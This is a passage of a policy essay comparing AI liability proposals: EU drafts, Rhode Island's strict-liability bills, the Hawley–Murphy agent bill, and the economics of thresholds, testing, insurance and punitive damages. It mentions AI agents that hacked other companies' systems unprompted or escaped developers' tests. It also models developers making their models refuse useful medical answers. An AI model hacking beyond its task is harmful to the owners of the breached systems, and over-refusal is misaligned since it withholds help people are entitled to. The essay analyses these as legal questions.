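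The Commission chose a weaker rule in its draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022, which would have kept fault as the basis of liability but helped victims prove it. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission left strict liability to a later review. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the draft because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October.

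In July 2025, the Parliament published a study that the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini wrote for its legal affairs committee. Bertolini returned to strict liability for high-risk systems and recommended giving victims a single responsible operator to sue. The rental business in the PocketOS example would then not have to work out which of three companies was at fault.

Bertolini's proposal relies on the AI Act's category of high-risk systems, which is a poor match for accidents because regulators drew it partly for other purposes. The Act's list includes software that ranks job applicants, because an unfair ranking can violate someone's rights, but it does not include a general-purpose model merely because the model can hack.

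The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Like products liability in the US, it requires victims to prove a defect. It covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, so it would not cover the rental business's bookings.

### Rhode Island's comparison with a human

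Two Rhode Island General Assembly bills, both titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, propose strict liability for very different ranges of AI systems. The 2025 bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, along with many modified copies. The 2026 bill dropped both thresholds and covers nearly any AI system.

Both bills make the developer liable "regardless of the degree of care" it took, but only if the system did something that would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, the developer has to pay for the customer's injuries even if it trained the bot with great care, because a human assistant who said that would be negligent.

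Under this rule, a developer is liable for harm caused by its AI system's faulty conduct, even if the developer itself was not at fault. Employers are similarly liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if they were careful in hiring and training. The law professor Paul Ohm made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing in September 2026. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his remark that a report on OpenAI's incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout.

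Christopher Gilrein, of the technology industry group TechNet, told the legislature that strict liability usually applies to inherently dangerous activities and not to general-purpose technology (Gilrein, 2026). That is correct for the strict liability that covers blasting and keeping tigers. But employers' liability for their employees has never depended on danger, and a bookshop has to pay for the harm its delivery driver carelessly causes. Because the Rhode Island bill resembles that rule, it does not need to distinguish ordinary systems from dangerous ones.

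The bill has more difficulty with cases where somebody else was at fault. State Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of the 2025 version, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the bill was about harm "the user never intended". That version also excused the developer if the user or an intermediary could have reasonably anticipated the system's conduct, so a developer would have become safer from lawsuits as its model's faults became better known. The 2026 version sensibly replaced this with a requirement that the conduct not result from a user's or intermediary's negligence. If PocketOS was careless with its token, the rental business would still lose against Anthropic and would have to sue PocketOS.

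The 2026 bill also changed two defences in a way that could leave some victims worse off than they are now. A developer is not liable if its system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, or if the system performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be negligent in a person. These were defences only to strict liability in 2025, but the 2026 bill made them absolute defences to any liability, including under the common law. Suppose a developer skips a cheap safety test, and its medical model then makes an error that a competent nurse might also have made. At present the patient could sue the developer for skipping the test, but under the bill the developer would win because the model met the standard of care for a nurse.

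The 2026 text still refers to a "covered model" although it no longer defines the term. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, so a small business that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails could be strictly liable as a developer.

Neither version appears to have become law. A Senate committee held the 2025 companion bill for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) shows that the newer bill was introduced on 27 February 2026. News From The States reports that legislators passed safety rules for companion chatbots in the 2026 session but hesitated over broader regulation of AI.

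### Hacking agents and the bills in Congress

At the federal level, some people who oppose most other AI rules support liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause conflicts over who pays.

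Part of the doubt concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no employee at the AI companies told an agent to attack anyone. Johnson quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, as saying that he would not look to the current statute for a charge. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees, arguing that after several incidents a company can no longer claim not to know what its agents can do. This argument resembles the known-tendency rule for animals, though criminal courts may require knowledge of the particular intrusion.

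Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend that statute with their AI Agent Accountability Act. A Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes the bill's terms. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly or recklessly letting an agent cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it both lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

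The bill's provision on developers combines a capability test with negligence, so it is not strict liability, although the senators' speeches could give that impression. After the incidents of 2026, the capability test will exclude few serious coding agents, so most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would have trouble defending its safeguards as reasonable, because it resumed its test after staff had found the software store compromised. If an agent broke into a hospital's network despite reasonable safeguards, its developer would owe the hospital nothing under the bill.

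In a release carried by Targeted News Service on 1 October 2026, Hawley's office said the senators had "announced" the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced. It has not become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

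Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, is at an earlier stage. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to her announcement on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This would help parties like the rental business, which has no contract with the developer. But a statute can make lawsuits easier without imposing strict liability. It could clarify that developers owe strangers a duty of care, or make the developer prove that it was careful, and still excuse a careful one. Until Trahan introduces a final text, it would be premature to class the CLAIM Act as a strict liability bill.

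Two other federal proposals would not impose strict liability for abnormal danger either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would apply products liability to AI systems, so victims could sue over defective designs or missing warnings. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design against catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws, which might prevent states from using the ARCH Act or the Rhode Island bill, depending on its wording.

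### Five systems under four proposals

The table compares how the proposals treat several hypothetical systems. The customer-service bot belongs to a small shop, and a local software firm made it by fine-tuning a small model. The frontier chatbot took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and has a billion users. In the third row, a company gives the same model an administrator's password and lets it act without approval. The biological tool only proposes DNA sequences. The open-weight model took 10^25 operations to train and is very good at hacking, and its developer has never done a larger run. "Negligence" means that the proposal leaves existing law unchanged, and "not covered" means the same for a proposal that deals only with hacking.

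| System | ARCH Act | European Parliament, 2020 | Rhode Island, 2026 | Hawley–Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bot | Negligence | Fault, but the operator must prove it took care | Strict for the software firm if a human assistant would have been negligent | Not covered |
| Frontier chatbot | Strict for the developer once the harm is catastrophic | Fault, unless the annex lists it | Strict for the developer from the first injury, on the same condition | Not covered while it only answers questions |
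| Same model as an agent | As for the chatbot, with the deployer exempt | Strict for the operator if the annex lists this use | Strict for the developer, unless the deployer was careless | Fault, for developer and operator |
| Biological design tool | Negligence | Probably fault, since a scientist directs it | Strict for some accidents, but not for deliberate misuse | Not covered |
| Open-weight hacking model | Negligence | Probably nothing for the developer once it stops supporting the model | Strict if the model attacks unprompted, but not if a user intends the attack | Fault, if someone runs it as an agent |

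The result for the biological tool looks the most wrong. The Future of Life Institute gives help with a bioweapon as its first example of catastrophic harm, yet its bill would probably exempt the developer of a tool made specifically for designing organisms. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute published in 2025, is a real example of how little compute such tools need. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives

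6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about 45 times below the ARCH Act's line. (Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, as a precaution.) A single-task tool can be dangerous *because* of its task. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A liability bill could do the same.

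The ARCH Act would not cover the open-weight model because its developer has never done a training run above 10^26 operations. A large company that had done one such run would be strictly liable for a foreseeable catastrophe if it published exactly the same weights. The rights of people harmed by a power cut would therefore depend on a training run that had nothing to do with it. The Rhode Island bill has no compute threshold and would cover the small developer, but only if nobody had asked the model to attack. That condition excludes the most likely danger from a free hacking tool, which is that someone uses it to hack.

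The proposals disagree about who should pay when the property company's agent shuts down the boilers and floods forty homes. The ARCH Act would give the tenants nothing, because the damage is far below $1 billion, and it would exempt the property company from strict liability even after a much worse accident. Under the Rhode Island bill, the developer would be strictly liable if the company had been careful, even though the developer might not have known that anyone was using its model to run boilers. The European Parliament's proposal would have made the company strictly liable because it chose to connect the boilers, provided that the annex listed such systems. This seems the best of the three approaches, but the proposal's €1 million cap on property damage would leave each household with at most €25,000 if they all lost the same amount, which might not cover the repairs.

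The ARCH Act is better suited to agents that escape from a developer's own tests, because it covers development and training as well as release. A model with no customers can therefore trigger strict liability if it causes a catastrophe. But none of the publicly known break-ins of 2026 came close to the Act's thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage. Hugging Face could have used the Act against OpenAI only if a court treated the attack as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

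Pooling deaths across all users classifies the frontier chatbot more by its popularity than by its design. If it contributes to one death a year for every ten million users, a billion users produce 100 deaths and the developer is strictly liable. A rival with the same death rate and 900 million users causes 90 deaths, and its developer is not strictly liable. The 90 bereaved families should not have a weaker claim because their relatives used the less popular product, although there is a reasonable argument for treating scale as a source of danger when one company controls every copy.

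A shop that employs a person to answer customers' questions is already liable for that person's careless advice, so there is a case for including the customer-service bot in Rhode Island's column, even though few people would call it abnormally dangerous. Oddly, the bill would make the software firm that fine-tuned the bot liable, while the shop that replaced its assistant with the bot would take on no extra liability.

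## How a dividing line changes what developers do

If a state enacted the ARCH Act, some developers would change their plans for their next models. A developer could make its model safer, or it could find a way to keep the model in the ordinary category without making it safer. How the legislature draws the line affects which option is more profitable.

### Reasons not to look

Suppose a statute makes a developer strictly liable once a test shows that its model can carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its new model has this ability. If it does, the expected harm is $50 million a year. A test costs $2 million. If the test reveals the ability, $5 million of safeguards will cut the expected harm to $10 million a year.

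Without the test, the expected harm is $20 million (0.4 × 50). With it, the total expected cost in millions is

2 + 0.4 × (5 + 10) = 8

so the test is worth $12 million to society. A developer that is strictly liable anyway, for example because of its training compute, will run the test to avoid paying the $20 million. But if only a test result can make it strictly liable, testing costs the developer $8 million and ignorance costs it nothing, unless a victim can prove that not testing was careless.

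Companies already have a commercial reason to avoid bad news about their products. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits strengthen this incentive, because test results can help a victim prove what caused an injury. The results can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites the Ford Pinto fuel tank case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, as one where the company's internal discussion of risks counted against it. It also quotes a guide to writing company documents that minimise litigation risk, which gives the example of an engineer e-mailing a supervisor about a potential liability in a design. Similarly, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), investigators' findings in cyber insurance are kept secret so that they can't become evidence of negligence.

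Applying strict liability to every model would remove one motive for secrecy, since victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages, and evidence about causation would become more dangerous to the company because victims would have little else to prove. He imagines a developer deciding whether to host a model or publish its weights. Publishing is riskier, but hosting would leave logs, and without them victims of a cyberattack would struggle to show which model the attacker used. A jury might find publishing careless under negligence, which would offset the advantage of leaving no logs, but nothing would offset it under strict liability.

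Evidence from the Japanese nuclear industry suggests that he is right to doubt the cure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though Japanese law had made nuclear operators strictly liable, without a cap, since the 1960s.

Kierans and colleagues nevertheless think that good records help a responsible developer. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that documents showing good governance can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI says in its defence that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release. The family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI's defence works only if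 liability depends on carelessness. Under strict liability, the same tests might reduce a punitive award or an insurance premium, but not the family's basic compensation.

A compute threshold avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on testing, although it misses some capable models. A legislature that prefers a capability threshold would have to require testing by outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that developers can disclose only what they know, and that outside evaluators are more independent. Independence may be hard to achieve, though. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models, and Ramakrishnan thinks many of these experts probably still have a financial stake in their old employers. Evaluators also need the companies' permission to test their models, unless the law gives them a right of access.

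Ramakrishnan also suggests several penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm or to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. In the example above, an expected penalty of more than $8 million would make testing the cheaper choice.

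Protected disclosure encourages developers to look for dangers by reducing the penalties for what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that reduce or waive penalties for a company that discovers a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Similarly, an American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days usually escapes a penalty from the aviation regulator, though an injured passenger can still sue. An AI statute could likewise rule out punitive damages for dangers that a developer had promptly disclosed. But if a test result triggered strict liability, the developer would still owe ordinary compensation that it could have avoided by not testing. Protected disclosure therefore seems a useful addition to a compute threshold or compulsory testing, but not a substitute for either.

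### Staying just under the line

Japan used to set fuel economy targets that dropped in steps as a car's weight increased. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that cars bunched at the weights where the target dropped. They estimated that manufacturers had made about a tenth of models heavier in response, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and do more damage to whatever they hit, so the rule made some cars more harmful to other people.

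Companies also adjust their size. Many French labour rules apply from 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a cluster of firms just below that number. They estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. Later French research suggested that part of the cluster came from firms under-reporting their staff.

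AI developers could stay below a compute threshold by training less or by counting differently. California counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model whose original training took 9.6 × 10^25 has only 4 × 10^24 left for all later training, including training it to refuse dangerous requests. A developer determined to stay below the threshold might cut that safety training, which would make the model more dangerous.

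A developer could also split the system. Two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would both fall below the compute threshold, even if they always worked together. A statute could count the total compute of all the models in a system, but it would then need to define "system". Under a capability threshold, the developer might sell the dangerous skill as a separate add-on.

Developers are tempted to stay below the line because their costs jump when they cross it. Suppose a model would cause $30 million a year of residual harm whether its training stopped just below the compute line or just above it. Above the line, strict liability makes the developer pay that $30 million. If the extra training is worth only $25 million, the developer stops short, and the public gets a worse model and suffers the same harm. Unlike French labour rules, which cost a firm money even if it treats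 its workers well, strict liability costs a developer little unless its model hurts someone. Developers whose models leave the most residual harm therefore gain the most from staying under the line.

Bunching isn't always a failure. If a developer makes its model worse at attacking browsers to keep it below a capability threshold, it has done what the legislature wanted, provided that the model's ability fell and not just its score. This favors using a property that is close to the danger. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations is not good evidence of bunching, because the company has recommended a lower threshold.

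A developer can also leave the dangerous step to someone else. If strict liability applies to agents that act without approval, the developer could ship its agent with approval required and let customers turn that requirement off. If it applies to whoever hosts the model, a small separate company could do the hosting. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as firms moved hazardous work into companies with few assets. Other differences between industries may explain part of that increase. Making the developer and the deployer jointly liable would reduce the incentive to shift the dangerous step, at least when the developer supplied everything needed for the dangerous set-up.

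### Help that a developer would withhold

A model that answers questions about medicines helps many people and occasionally gives information to someone who uses it for self-harm. Ramakrishnan argues that a strictly liable developer would make its model refuse such questions far too often, because the developer would pay for the rare injury but receive only part of the benefit from the good answers.

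Suppose an answer about a safe dose is worth $2 to the person who asks and earns the developer one cent. One answer in ten million contributes to an injury for which a court would award $5 million, so the expected harm is 50 cents per answer. Society still gains $1.50 per answer. A strictly liable developer would lose 49 cents per answer, so it would have the model refuse. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay nothing as long as answering was reasonable, so it would let the model answer.

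The same reasoning applies to code that a user might turn into a weapon, or to a diagnosis that is plausible but wrong. Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to affect which markets developers enter. Consumer chatbots reach more people with mental health problems than business software does, so a developer might leave the consumer market even if both markets were otherwise equally profitable. Similarly, he notes, liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. Ball adds that in the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find affordable insurance, or any at all.

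Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and pay for the benefits separately. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits outsiders. He considers excusing developers from paying for harm a poorly targeted subsidy, because it rewards risky products whether or not they do any good.

Ramakrishnan replies that subsidies would have to be very precise. If the government gave the developer in the example $100 million a year for general research, the developer would take the money and still have its model refuse, because it would lose 49 cents on each answer. A payment of 50 cents per answer would change its decision. But an official would have to decide which kinds of answer deserved a payment and how much to pay for each, for every subject people ask about, and companies could collect money by generating questions. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would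 enact such a scheme or that anyone could run it well.

He seems right about that, but the example exaggerates the problem by assuming the developer earns only a cent. People who pay for a model notice when it refuses to help, and some will switch to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to answer questions its customers value. The loss is more serious when the benefits go to people who aren't customers, such as the users of a free program when a volunteer uses the model to find its security flaws.

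The objection is also weaker if strict liability covers only a short list of dangerous abilities, since an answer about dosage would stay under negligence. Defenders would still lose some help with hacking tasks, but developers already withhold some of that help without strict liability. If Anthropic had to pay for every attack that got through Fable 5's classifiers, it would have less reason to narrow them.

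Negligence liability can also make developers too cautious, as Ramakrishnan concedes, because lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes. He thinks judges can limit this with early dismissals, including no-duty rulings, which would protect useful answers but leave some victims without compensation.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Ramakrishnan's most technical objection is that strict liability gives a company poor incentives if an accident would bankrupt it. In his example, a developer has assets of $5 billion, and its model might cause $200 billion of harm. Without precautions the chance is 2%. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. Under strict liability, its expected cost is

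cost of the regime + chance of the accident × $5 billion

because it can't lose more than it has. Society bears the full $200 billion. The table gives the resulting costs in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of the accident | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
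| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. Moving from basic to advanced would cost the developer $40 million but reduce its expected payment by only $25 million.

A negligence rule can do better because a developer that takes enough care owes no damages. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer can comply for $50 million, or choose the basic regime and expect to pay $60 million. It complies, and society's expected cost falls from $2,010 million to $1,050 million.

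But if courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs the developer $200 million. The basic regime still costs it only $60 million, so it ignores the standard and chooses the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. This is a problem for Ramakrishnan because, under Hand's formula, courts should require the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. In this example, negligence works better than strict liability only if courts require less care than they should.

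Some uncertainty about the standard could help. If the developer chooses the advanced regime and has a chance *q* of losing in court, its expected cost in millions is

50 + 25*q*

which is below 60 as long as *q* is below 0.4. The advanced regime is therefore its cheapest choice if it has a better than 60% chance of persuading a jury that this regime was enough. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about company politics. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that extra precautions may save the business, whereas under strict liability they have no such argument.

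The result also depends heavily on the developer's wealth. The next table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced regime required | Negligence, comprehensive regime required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $20 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $40 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

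Once a developer's assets exceed $37.5 billion, strict liability leads to the best choice, and a negligence rule that requires only the advanced regime does worse. Google and Meta are worth far more than that, so the problem arises for them only with even larger disasters. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion chooses between a release that might cause $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one that might cause $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

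Under strict liability, $5 billion would cover 2.5% of the victims' losses, and under negligence a developer that had complied would owe them nothing.

Liability can encourage recklessness after a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that knows it will probably go bankrupt when a court orders it to pay. Until then, it may take large risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because a second disaster could hardly make its position worse. He thinks any liability rule would have this effect to some extent, though a negligence rule would probably reduce it.

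### Rules between negligence and strict liability

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would let a jury infer carelessness when a model's behaviour resembled a crime or clearly violated people's reasonable expectations of its safety. The jury could draw that inference if a health chatbot invented plainly false information, but not if it made a plausible mistake, so developers would have less reason to withhold medical help. Developers would have no threshold to keep their models below, and test records could still help a careful developer defend itself. Ramakrishnan thinks the rule would also help victims who can't find an expert willing to testify against the AI companies.

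Under the stronger version, the developer would bear the burden of proof but could still win by showing that it took good precautions, so even a company facing bankruptcy would have some reason to take them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) would instead reverse the burden on causation. A developer that did not register with a public authority how it trains and runs its models would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. That would encourage it to keep good logs, but logs can't settle whether a troubled user would have acted differently without the chatbot, and the developer would lose every case in which nobody could tell.

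Ball takes the opposite approach and would let developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which it regards as a crude replacement for liability insurance. Ball's protection is narrower because it covers only misuse by users, but such misuse includes some of the worst dangers.

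Compulsory insurance most directly addresses the risk that a developer goes bankrupt before paying full damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes requiring cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before deployment. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy would not be allowed to proceed. Because the required cover could rise gradually, developers would gain less by keeping a model just under any given score.

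In Ramakrishnan's example, full insurance for a strictly liable developer would cost at least $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. No insurer is likely to cover the full $200 billion of harm, and the Future of Life Institute expects some AI disasters to exceed what any insurer can absorb. But partial cover can create the same incentive. With $40 billion of cover, the premiums for the three regimes, from basic to comprehensive, would be about $400 million, $200 million and $40 million. Adding the cost of each regime gives $410 million, $250 million and $240 million, so the comprehensive regime is still the cheapest. The incentive works only if the insurer can check which regime the developer follows.

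Weil would also use punitive damages to make developers pay for disasters that never happened. In his example of the AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the participants would receive an extra $2 billion in all, or $20 million each. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses paying part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

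The proposal would make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still have money, but it faces serious legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. Courts are also reluctant to award large multiples of the actual loss, and his award is 200 times the loss. He therefore thinks the change is more likely to come from a legislature.

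The amount of the award would be difficult to set even with a statute. If a smaller accident that led to a lawsuit had only a one in ten chance of happening, an award of $2 billion would have cost the developer $200 million in expectation, a tenth of the risk it created. Developers might also try to prevent the small accidents that lead to awards without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Weil concedes this and wants courts to award more when the same precautions would have reduced the risk of both.

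Regulation before release doesn't depend on a victim surviving to sue or a developer being able to pay. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging, and that independent experts or officials need legal power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. Weil still prefers liability, arguing that regulators know less than the companies do and that written rules spread established precautions well but do little to make anyone look for new ones.

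Their positions are closer than they sound, because Weil's compulsory insurance would also stop a release until someone outside the company approved it. He would give that decision to an insurer with its own money at risk. But an insurer that covered $40 billion of a possible $200 billion loss would have no financial stake in the other $160 billion, so a public authority would still need the power to refuse releases that carry risks of that size.
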